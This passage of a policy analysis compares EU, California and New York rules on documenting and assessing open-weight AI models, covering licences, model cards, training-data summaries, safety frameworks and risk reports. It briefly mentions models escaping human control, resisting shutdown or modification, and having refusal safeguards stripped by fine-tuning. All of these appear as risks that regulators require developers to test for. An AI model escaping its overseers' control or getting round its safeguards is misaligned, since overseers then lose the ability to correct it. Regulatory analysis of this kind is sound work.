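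The exemption is least certain for licences that ban particular uses. Hugging Face points out that the guidelines first require a licence to allow use without restrictions, then accept specific, safety-related restrictions. Under the later passage, a restriction must address a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, and must be proportionate and based on objective criteria. A ban on using a model to develop biological weapons should meet this test, but a long general policy may not. Llama 4's policy, for example, also bans generating fake reviews, which is reasonable to forbid but hard to describe as a threat to public safety.

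These distinctions fit the drafters' first reason for the exemption, economic growth, better than their second, transparency. Companies contribute more to growth when they can sell products based on a model, so it makes sense to reward licences that allow this. But the 700-million-user clause doesn't make a Llama model any less transparent. If Meta published the same weights and documents under the MIT licence, a regulator would know no more about the model, yet Meta would have fewer documentation duties.

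### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

For models with systemic risk, Recital 104 says that transparency and an open licence should not be "a sufficient reason to exclude compliance". It does not explain why, but the second reason for the exemption suggests an answer. Openness can replace a duty to provide information, but the extra duties for these models, in Article 55, mostly require action: the developer must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Publishing the weights does none of this, although it lets outsiders test the model once attackers also have it.

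This doesn't fully explain why the three lifted duties also apply again. The most likely reason is that the AI Office needs the technical documentation to judge whether the developer's testing was adequate. The representative matters because many developers of the strongest open-weight models are in China, and the AI Office would otherwise have nobody in the Union to contact.

The duty to protect the model against theft makes sense for open-weight models only before release, while the developer is still testing the model and may decide to change or withhold it. Once the weights are public, anyone can download them, so the duty no longer serves a purpose.

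The table shows the duties the developer of the example release would have in three situations. In the second and third, the developer has persuaded the Commission that the model carries no systemic risk.

| Duty | Systemic risk, any licence | No systemic risk, MIT licence | No systemic risk, Llama-style licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream providers | Yes | No | Yes |
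| Authorised representative, if the developer is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Yes | No | No |

The smaller model's developer would owe the duties in the second or third situation without having to persuade anyone. A developer using the MIT license owes a copyright policy and a training summary at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but everything in the table at 1.01 × 10²⁵. A developer just below the threshold therefore has a reason to end training early, even if a little more training would make the model better without making it more dangerous.

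### The dispute over its scope

Open-source groups began lobbying for relief while the Act was still a draft. In a joint paper, EleutherAI's *supporting OS in the AIAct*, organisations including Hugging Face, GitHub and Open Future warned of "impractical barriers" for contributors to open projects. They asked lawmakers to confirm that developers would not become subject to the Act's requirements by collaborating on open-source components and placing them in public repositories. GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, argued to policymakers in Brussels that developers should be exempt. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* also credits the open-source community with pioneering model documentation, which later shaped official transparency requirements.

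The concern about burdens is strongest for volunteers and small laboratories, and the final Act addresses much of it. The concern is much weaker for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. On the Commission's assumptions, the example release took about 8.1 million chip-hours, so the main training run alone would have cost about $16 million at two dollars per chip-hour. An organisation that can pay for that can also afford to document and test the model. The main exception would be a research group that trained a very large but unremarkable model on donated computing time. Hugging Face suggests that such a group contest the classification, for example by showing that its model is less capable than models that carry no systemic risk.

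For some time the dispute was largely theoretical. When Hugging Face published its guide in August 2025, it could not name a model that both carried systemic risk and had a free and open licence. Such a model probably exists now, because open-weight models have since come close to the top of the rankings.

Some of the same groups also want the Act to require more disclosure from developers that don't qualify for the exemption. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* comments on the third draft of the code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show compliance. It objects that downstream providers would no longer receive certain information, especially about energy use, the handling of personal or prohibited data, and particular evaluations, which help them judge where they can safely use a model. Mozilla's *The EU’s AI Act at One Year* (2025) supports duties on large laboratories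 because otherwise the work of checking a model would fall entirely on the smaller companies that use it.

The groups did win one practical change for open-source developers above the threshold. Osborne reports that the same draft of the code stopped requiring an acceptable use policy in the model documentation and let developers answer "none exists". Otherwise, a developer using the MIT licence, which bans no uses, would have had to write a policy that the licence did not support.

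### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has no general exemption for open-source models. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and it defines deploying as letting a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Publishing weights clearly falls within this definition. The law's words "modification" and "copying" describe a download better than a chat service, whose customers don't receive a copy of the model.

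The definition excludes making a model available mainly so that someone can develop or evaluate it. A developer could therefore send the weights to an outside laboratory for testing without having to publish a report. But the developer could hardly describe a public download as an evaluation, because most people who download a model want to use it.

SB 53 imposes the same duties whatever licence a developer chooses and whether or not it charges. Small developers get relief through the revenue limit. A non-profit below that limit that published a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have only the lighter duties, while Meta would have the heavier ones even if it switched to the MIT licence. New York's RAISE Act has no general open-source exemption either. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined deployment much as SB 53 does, as making a model foreseeably available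 to others for use, modification or copying. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

European and American law differ less on open-source models than the AI Act's exemption suggests. The exemption normally helps only models below 10²⁵ FLOP, which are too small for SB 53 to cover. Above 10²⁶ FLOP, neither the AI Act nor SB 53 makes a general allowance for open licences. The laws differ mainly between these thresholds, where the example release falls. In that range, the full European duties apply even to a model under the MIT licence, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose none, however restrictive the licence.

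## What the technical documentation must contain

The AI Act's documentation duties build on the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 while at Google. They later moved to Hugging Face, and the site adopted the format, according to Chae, Kim and colleagues in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). A Hugging Face model card is a text file with a machine-readable header. Most cards focus on the model's performance. The standard template has sections on bias, risks and limitations, but developers can skip them.

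Legislators have since made parts of the model card compulsory. The EU has a documentation form that serves much the same purpose, and California lets developers covered by SB 53 use a model card as their transparency report if it has the required content. According to the law firm ZwillGen, that content includes the release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) notes that California requires developers to publish this information, while similar disclosures under the AI Act go to regulators.

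### Who receives what under the AI Act

Two annexes to the EU AI Act set the minimum content. Annex XI covers the technical documentation that a developer keeps for the AI Office and national authorities. It starts with a general description of the model: its intended tasks, the systems it can go into, its use policy, release date, distribution, architecture, number of parameters, inputs and outputs, and licence. The developer must then explain how it designed and trained the model, why it made the main choices, where the data came from, how it filtered the data, and how much compute, time and energy it used.

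The European Commission's *Annex XII* covers what downstream companies receive. It repeats the general description and adds practical details, such as the maximum input length and the software versions that work with the model. It leaves out compute, energy and the reasons for design choices. Downstream companies are entitled to know the data's type, origin and curation methods, but not its quantity.

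The annexes do not specify how precise the documentation must be. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of the voluntary code of practice, specifies this for each field, with tick boxes showing whether the information is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. Developers give downstream companies their share without waiting for a request. They give officials information only when the AI Office requests it, either for itself or for a national authority. The AI Office must state the purpose of each request and limit it to what is strictly necessary.

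The table fills in the main fields for the example release. It assumes that the model handles only text, has an MIT licence and was trained on crawled web pages and public datasets. The training figures cover the main run, which uses 10,000 H100 chips at half their peak speed and one kilowatt of power per chip, including cooling. The last column shows what the developer must publish in the separate summary of training content.

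| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer made of experts | Same | Same | – |
| Total parameters | 2.2 × 10¹² | More than 1 trillion | More than 1 trillion | – |
| Intended uses | Conversation, programming, data analysis | Same | Same | – |
| Licence | Link to the MIT licence | Same | Type: free and open source | – |
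| Acceptable use policy | None exists | Same | Same | – |
| Training process and reasons for it | About 600 words | Same | – | – |
| Origin of the data | Web crawling, public datasets | Same | Same | Large datasets by name, main web domains |
| Training tokens | 4.0 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹³ | – | More than 10 trillion |
| Training time | 34 days; 3.4 × 10⁵ chip-days | 1 to 3 months | – | – |
| Training compute | 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |
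| Energy used in training | 8.1 × 10³ MWh | Same | – | – |
| Compute to generate 100,000 tokens | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | Same | – | – |
| Hardware needed | – | – | 1.1 terabytes of memory at 4 bits per weight | – |

The drafters evidently had closed models in mind. Downstream companies receive only a range for the number of parameters, which protects a trade secret if the weights are private but is pointless if anyone can download them and count the parameters. For an open-weight model, the information in the column for downstream companies is in practice also public.

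The Form requires developers to record evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash, but only officials are entitled to it. A secure hash is a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. People who download the model from a third party need the hash most, because they want to know whether their copy is the original.

The Form also has a field for total parameters but none for active ones, so an official checking the example release's compute could easily use the total and get a figure about 37 times too high. The developer should give the active count in the field for its method of measurement, because the official couldn't detect the mistake from the rest of the Form.

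The most serious omission is that the Form has no field for test results or known failures, although Article 53 says downstream companies should gain "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. For models with systemic risk, a second part of Annex XI partly addresses this by requiring a detailed account of the developer's evaluations and their results, any adversarial testing, and how the system's software components fit together. The European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025) moves these items to its chapter on safety and security, which also covers risk reports. The items go to regulators, so a company choosing between two models may not see the results for either.

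The lengths that the Form recommends for its descriptive fields add up to only about 3,000 words. Most of the work is collecting the facts, particularly about data, and a developer that kept no records during training will struggle to reconstruct them. If a cloud supplier withholds the information needed to estimate energy use, the developer may enter "N/A" but should say what is missing.

Developers don't have to use the Form. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Meta had declined to sign the code as of January 2026, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed it. Developers that don't sign must still provide whatever the annexes require of them and, under Article 53, show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first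 formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, and that it expected developers to have drafted their documentation by then.

### The public summary of training content

The training summary is the only document here that every developer must publish, even developers of exempt open-source models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the summary's main purpose as helping people exercise their rights, for example authors whose books a developer may have copied or users whose messages it may have collected. The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning.

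How much a developer must reveal depends on the source of the data:

- **Public datasets.** The developer names and links to each large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind used in training. If the example release took 20 trillion tokens from public datasets, the cut-off would be 600 billion tokens. A general description is enough for the rest.
- **Crawled web pages.** The developer names its crawlers, describes how they behave (whether they respect paywalls, for instance) and gives the dates of collection. It also lists the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken. Small companies list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
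- **Licensed data.** The developer discloses only that it has licensing deals and what kinds of content they cover, since the rights holders are parties to the deals.
- **Other private datasets.** The developer names them only if their use is already publicly known, and otherwise describes them in general terms.
- **User data.** The developer discloses whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and which services those were.
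- **Synthetic data.** The developer names any general-purpose model on the market whose output it used for training, and describes any other model it used in this way.

The synthetic data field can reveal distillation, where a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's output. A compute threshold largely misses this practice. The developer must publicly name the stronger model even if the small model is exempt from the other documentation requirements, though the entry's accuracy depends on the developer's honesty.

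Other parts of the template are coarse. For text, the developer picks one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The example release (40 trillion tokens) and the smaller model (30 trillion) both fall in the top range, and the middle range spans a factor of ten thousand. Developers don't have to reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources, which the Commission regards as a trade secret. A novelist can learn from the template that a developer crawled a certain site, but not whether it trained on her novel. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer questions about domains missing from the list.

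The developer must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the EU market, both on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. For an open-weight release, that includes the download page.

Early compliance was poor. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched in January 2026 for published summaries and found four, plus a similar document that Microsoft did not call a summary. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Enforcement was still seven months away, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a missing summary was not always a breach.

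Each of the five documents could score up to 242 points. Apertus, a family of open models from a Swiss public initiative, scored highest, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. Its answer to whether public data had gone into the model was that the company follows the law on personal information. These results count against the argument that only large companies can afford good documentation, although five documents are too few for much of a comparison.

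A high grade doesn't always mean that a reader learns much. Bria, an Israeli company, got a B+ and an A for a model trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little information. The grades measure how well a developer has filled in the template, not whether the template requires enough.

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of generative AI in general, so it can reach the example release, which is too small for SB 53. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes the first disclosures as broad and vague. OpenAI's disclosure lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, a description that would fit almost any large language model. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*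 (Popular AI, 2026), an illustrator who wonders whether her drawings were used might get a dataset's name and collection period to follow up, but no searchable list of works. xAI is challenging the law in court, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and compels speech.

Orr argues that even a more detailed list of a dataset's contents would omit the developer's reasons for choosing them, which are what others could contest. Developers assemble datasets through trial and error, then describe the process as a tidy sequence of steps. The Model Documentation Form has a field for the reasons behind key training choices, with a recommended length of 200 words, but only officials can see it.

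### What developers publish without a legal duty

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found that 99.6% had a model card, 85% an explicit licence, 75.2% safety-specific fields and 21.2% an acceptable use policy.

The figure for cards is high partly because the models chosen were popular. An earlier study by Liang and colleagues, cited by Blankvoort and colleagues, covered Hugging Face much more widely and found cards for only 44.2% of models. The figure for use policies is low partly because Chae and colleagues did not count Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample. They excluded it because neither the models' cards nor their licences mention it. Including it would raise the share to about 40%, but leaving it out seems right because a policy that users never come across does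 little to guide them.

To measure attention to safety, the researchers searched the cards for keywords in twelve categories of risk taken from an American government framework. This method detects only whether a developer mentions a subject, so "We did not test for cyber risks" would count the same as a page of test results. Some of the keywords are also very broad. The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's "coding capabilities" would count towards this category. That may explain much of why 256 of the 500 models scored in it. The counts probably greatly overstate the true level of safety documentation.

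The number of downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how many of these keywords a card contained (R² < 0.01). The developer's identity mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to have many keywords, and those for Qwen models few. The sample contains only popular models, so it can't show how they compare with obscure ones. But among popular models, developers don't seem to gain downloads by documenting more, or to document more as their audience grows. If so, market demand alone is unlikely to produce better cards, which is a reason for a legal minimum.

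According to the researchers, many cards also warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any tests, the failures observed or the conditions in which safeguards stop working. They add that cards rarely identify the other models that influenced a release, for example by generating its training data or grading its answers. Without that information, a company building on the model can't tell whether the model's tendency to refuse requests came from the developer's own work or from a competitor's model.

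### A safety card, and why licences undercut use policies

Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" to supply the missing information. The developer would first list the models that shaped the release, say whether each did so through synthetic data, distillation, imitation or feedback, and give the share of training data that came from them, if known. The developer would then describe each stage of safety training and say whether the feedback came from people or from an AI model. Finally, the developer would report how the model responded to harmful requests made directly, in paraphrase, through role-play and over several turns. This part would also include the size of the test, any known failures and what the developer did not test.

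The template's entries on tampering are the most useful for open-weight models. The developer would disclose whether someone can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, whether the developer confirmed this by testing, and how much effort it took. Neither an ordinary model card nor the Model Documentation Form has a field for this information. The template is weaker where it relies on tick boxes. A box for "resists role-play jailbreaks" records only a yes or no, but a company deciding whether to add its own filters needs to know how often the model fails.

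The proposal also covers use policies, which conflict with the most common licences. Of the 500 models, 61.4% have permissive open-source licences, mostly Apache 2.0. Suppose the developer of the example release chose Apache 2.0 and posted a policy on its website that forbids using the model to write malware. The licence gives everyone a broad right to use, change and share the model, and its conditions for sharing do not include obeying the policy. Someone who downloads the files has not agreed to the policy and may not know it exists. American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to. The developer would therefore have little legal basis for acting against someone who used the model to write malware, even if it could identify them.

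Writing the ban into the licence would make it easier to enforce, but the standard definition of open source rules out licences that discriminate between fields of use. Even so, 17.8% of the models have custom licences that restrict use. The researchers suggest a revised Apache 2.0 that attaches a use policy and ends the rights of anyone who seriously breaches it. Anyone who shared a modified model would have to state the change in an accompanying model card.

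The revised licence uses Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, which is probably too broad for the AI Act's open-source exemption. If the developer of the smaller model adopted this licence, it could lose its exemption and would then have to provide all the documentation in the table above. A shorter policy, limited to weapons and attacks on critical systems, would avoid the problem.

Even a well-drafted licence may be weak. Copyright generally requires a human author, and the researchers think courts are unlikely to treat weights as protected, which would undermine a licence based on copyright. The developer also can't see what people do with their copies of the model. A use policy for an open-weight model is therefore mostly a statement of what the developer considers acceptable, and a regulator shouldn't treat it as equal to a safeguard that works without the user's cooperation.

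### Unread documents and flattering ones

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform the people they are meant for. They also impose costs, crowd out more useful information and can widen the gap between more and less educated readers. Chae and colleagues reply that this criticism mainly concerns ordinary consumers, whereas model card readers are technically capable.

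That answer works better for some of the documents than for others. Officials at the AI Office read the files as part of their job, and engineers need to know the maximum input length to make a product work. The training summary is closer to a privacy notice. Its intended readers include individual artists and authors, who would have to find it, understand it and work out what a list of domains means for them. The finding on downloads also partly supports the critics, since users don't appear to favour models with fuller cards, though they may get their information elsewhere.

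Documentation can have an effect even if few people read it. To fill in the compute field, a developer has to work out whether it has crossed a threshold, and a regulator can hold the developer accountable if its written answer turns out to be false. But these benefits come from a short list of precise fields, so they do little to justify a long template. The researchers also warn against overloading the card.

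The other common objection is that developers describe their own models too favourably. The researchers concede this and suggest outside audits and checks by hosting platforms. They also expect selective disclosure to become harder when a model card, a use policy and a licence must be consistent with each other. This is unconvincing, because one company writes all three and can make them consistently flattering.

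Open weights allow a better check on some entries. Without the developer's permission, anyone with the files and suitable hardware can count the parameters, repeat a benchmark or test a claim that the model refuses 95% of harmful requests, all on the version the developer released. Claims about training data are harder to check. To confirm that a developer filtered out personal data or respected authors' opt-outs, an inspector would need access to the data or to the people who prepared it.

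## What developers must disclose about severe risks

Technical documentation explains how a developer built a model, but most of it is irrelevant to whether the model could help someone make a weapon or hack a power company. Laws on severe risks require two other documents, a safety framework and a risk report. The safety framework is a standing document that describes how the developer looks for severe risks, which test results would lead it to add safeguards or hold a model back, and who decides. The risk report covers one model and gives the test results, the safeguards and the developer's reasons for releasing it.

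The framework and the risk report are each much less useful without the other. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to publish any model that can break into a simulated corporate network unaided, and its risk report shows that a new model did so in three of ten attempts. A reader would need both documents to see that publishing the model would break the promise.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

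Article 55 of the AI Act (reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*) requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The framework and risk report come from the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, not from Article 55. The chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), turns the four duties into ten commitments. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a developer that doesn't sign the code could show compliance with a gap analysis and should expect more scrutiny from the AI Office.

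Developers that sign the chapter must assess four risks for every covered model:

- that it helps people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- that it enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- that humans lose the ability to direct it, modify it or shut it down
- that it helps someone manipulate large populations or important decision-makers

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, the developer describes how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a range of numbers or a label such as "moderate". The Code lists the way a developer distributes its model and how easily someone could remove the safeguards among the things that can increase risk, so the developer's risk assessment has to cover the decision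 to publish the weights.

The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has set in its framework. For the four risks above, the criteria must be measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached. The developer of the example release might define a hacking tier as completing a 32-step attack on a simulated network without help. A model that completes 28 steps hasn't reached that tier, but the Code requires a safety margin in case the tests understate the model's abilities, the model improves later or the safeguards fail. Unlike a closed developer, an open-weight developer can't add safeguards if users discover a better technique, so its margin has to allow for everything others may do with the model for years.

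Signatories may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This goes beyond disclosure, although developers judge their own models against criteria they wrote themselves.

The tests must elicit the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could. For open weights, this suggests a worst-case evaluation, because the attacker can retrain the model. Testers also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so the developer of the example release, planned for next month, should already have started.

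The developer must also use qualified outside evaluators who don't depend on it financially or otherwise. It may go without them if it searches early and finds nobody suitable, but it must then account for the added uncertainty. It may also skip them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and must not raise materially different risks.

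This shortcut suits small updates to a closed model, but rarely suits a move from closed to open weights. Suppose a company has offered a model as a service for six months and now wants to publish the same weights. The benchmark scores would be identical, but the company's filters, account bans and monitoring wouldn't cover downloaded copies. The Code doesn't allow the shortcut if a known difference in safeguards could materially increase the risk, so the company should assess the model again.

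### What the AI Office receives

The Code calls its risk report a Safety and Security Model Report. For hacking alone, the report on the example release would have to include:

- the results of every relevant test, how the testers ran and scored it, and how people perform on the same tasks, where such a comparison exists
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test
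- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities
- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or the reason there were no such evaluators
- the developer's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions in which those reasons would no longer hold

Requiring random samples is sensible because a developer that chose its own examples could pick ones that make the model look harmless. The last item matters especially for open weights. One such condition might be someone sharing a fine-tuned copy that can complete the 32-step attack. If that is foreseeable, the developer needs to deal with it before release, because afterwards it can only warn people.

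The timetable works less well, because the AI Office may receive the test results only after the weights are public. Suppose the developer plans to publish the weights on Monday 1 March 2027. It must approve its framework by 15 February and give the AI Office the full text within five business days. The Model Report is due by 1 March. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can file an interim report by that date and send the full one up to 15 business days later, on 22 March. The interim report must give the reasons for the release but need not include the test results. People could therefore have been downloading the weights for three weeks before the AI Office receives the results.

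### Provisions that change once the weights are public

Several of the Code's provisions depend on the developer controlling the model, so they lapse or weaken when it publishes the weights:

| Provision | Closed model | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against theft | Continues | Ends |
| Withdrawal or recall | Stops all use through the developer's service | Stops only new downloads from the official page |
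| Filters on inputs and outputs | Cover every user | Cover only the developer's own hosted service |
| Monitoring of use | Can draw on the developer's logs | Relies largely on public traces, such as forums, software repositories and known malware |
| Access for outside researchers | Developer has to provide it | Anyone can download the released version, but not an unpublished version with fewer safeguards |
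| Updates to the Model Report | Can lead to new safeguards for everyone | Can warn people and inform later releases |

Samwald and colleagues state that the commitment to protect model weights from theft ends when the weights become public. Until then, the developer must guard against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

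The Code also exempts a model from this commitment if a more capable model is available to download. Each strong open-weight release can therefore remove the duty to protect weaker closed models from theft. This makes some sense, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. But the wording doesn't make clear how to compare models with different strengths. A closed model might be worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro at programming but better at biology, so a thief could still gain something dangerous by stealing it.

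The Code's rules on monitoring have a similar gap because they define monitoring as lasting only until the developer stops offering the model. If the developer of the example release took down the download page, its monitoring could end while thousands of private copies kept running.

The Code is less clear about when a developer must update its Model Report. For its most capable models, the developer must normally do so every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and opportunities to act haven't changed. The better reading is that an open-weight developer must also update the report when other people's work makes the model materially more dangerous, even if the files it released haven't changed. The Code lists further training, new tools and more computation at run time as reasons for an update, and doesn't limit these to changes the developer makes.

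The Code's rules on safeguards still apply to open-weight models, but they are harder to satisfy. Safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer distributes the model. Refusal training alone would probably not pass this test for an open-weight model, since AISI's testers bypassed it easily. Removing dangerous material from the training data is more promising because the effect remains in the downloaded weights. The Code also suggests withholding the weights at first, which lets the developer learn from how people use the hosted version.

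### California and New York

SB 53 has applied in California since 1 January 2026, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) notes. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework on their websites. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks from using its models internally. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days and explain the reasons for it.

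A large developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must include the basic facts required of every frontier developer. It must also summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps taken to follow the framework. This timing works well for open-weight models because the summary must be public by the time anyone can download the model.

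California doesn't choose the thresholds, prescribe particular tests or forbid the release of a dangerous model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that "mere transparency is insufficient". Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks answers part of this criticism, but gives them a reason to be vague. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to withhold any model that scores above 50% on a certain test. Singer and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make in applying the law.

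The law's definition of catastrophic risk also limits what developers must disclose. It covers only the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

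This definition leaves out a likely misuse of open weights. A criminal might download a model and direct it step by step through an attack on a hospital network. Because a human supervises the attack, it appears to fall outside the definition even if the model does most of the skilled work, so a developer could omit it from its summary. The EU Code would cover it, because its definition of the hacking risk includes making sophisticated attacks much easier for people to carry out.

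SB 53 is stricter on marginal risk. Developers may disregard the risk from information that is already public in a similar form only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). So a developer can't ignore a new open-weight model's instructions for making a toxin just because an older open-weight model gives the same ones. This prevents developers from using earlier releases to discount the risks of new ones, but they may have to report a risk that their own release barely increases.

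Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Some redactions that make sense for a closed model would be pointless for an open-weight one. For example, a developer can't reasonably call its model's architecture a trade secret when anyone can read it from the released files.

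New York's RAISE Act will impose duties very similar to California's from 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's ten subjects, transparency report and redaction rules almost word for word. Unlike California's law, it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, which gives New York firmer grounds for rejecting a vague framework. Large developers must also register with the state, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened.

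A developer that followed the Code would have to give the AI Office a full Model Report on the example release, but would not have to disclose anything about severe risks to California or New York, because the release is too small for either state's law to apply.

### What the public sees and what only officials see

The table compares what a developer that has signed the EU Code discloses with what a large developer discloses under the two state laws.

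| Information | EU Code of Practice | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text to the AI Office; public summary if necessary | Public, with redactions |
| Severe-risk test results | Full results to the AI Office; high-level public description if necessary | Public summary |
| Random samples from tests | AI Office | Not required |
| Outside evaluators | Available reports to the AI Office | Public statement of how far they took part |
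| Reasons for accepting the risk | Detailed account to the AI Office | No separate account required |
| Risks from the developer's internal use | Internal use described to the AI Office | Confidential summaries to a state office, normally every three months |

European officials therefore receive much more information than American officials do, although the American public has a firmer right to it. Under the Code, a developer publishes summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer of a closed model may be able to argue that publication is unnecessary because it can handle those risks itself. That argument is weak for open-weight models. Companies that run their own copies have to add their own safeguards, and the developer can reach all of them only by publishing.

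Even in California, lawmakers replaced a requirement to publish assessments of internal use with one for confidential summaries as the bill progressed, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. For an open-weight model, these assessments cover the period when the developer is using the model but outsiders can't test it, so they can't make up for the missing information.

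The AI Office's access isn't complete either, since developers may redact whatever applicable national security laws require. This could matter for developers in China and the United States, because officials in Brussels would have trouble judging whether a redaction was necessary.

A confidential report is useful only if officials have the time and expertise to question it. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting urged the European Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They had assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would have to follow the chapter, but warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years.

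### How much detail to publish

A detailed public account of a model's dangerous ability could help attackers. For example, publishing the prompts and training data that led a model to plan a biological attack would save them the work of finding these themselves. But if a report only rates the risk as "low", outsiders can't tell whether the testers tried hard, used an easy test or tested a version of the model that refused most of the questions.

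When a model's weights are open, secrecy about what it can do offers less protection, since attackers can run the model and find out. Detailed disclosure is also more useful, because outside researchers can repeat the tests. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 20% of the tasks in a public hacking test, and a university team gets 45% with the same files. Either the developer's testers didn't try hard enough or the report was wrong, and a regulator can investigate the discrepancy. If the developer had reported only a "low" rating, the university's result wouldn't contradict it.

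Secrecy about methods matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a published way around the safeguards will keep working on every copy already downloaded.

Developers should therefore publish test scores but withhold from the public the details that would help someone repeat an attack. The public report should name each test and give the result, the number of attempts, the tools available and whether the testers had removed the model's safeguards. The regulator should also receive the prompts, the fine-tuning data and the transcripts of successful attacks. California and New York allow this division because developers may redact information to protect public safety, but both states require only summaries, so the scores may not appear.

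The developer's report is still needed even though outsiders can repeat the tests. Many university groups don't have the hardware to run a model as large as the example release. Some tests use private questions or need specialists in dangerous pathogens. Outsiders also can't start testing until the weights are released, and by then attackers have them too. AISI's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, for example, came out about a month after Kimi's weights.

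### What open-weight developers disclose in practice

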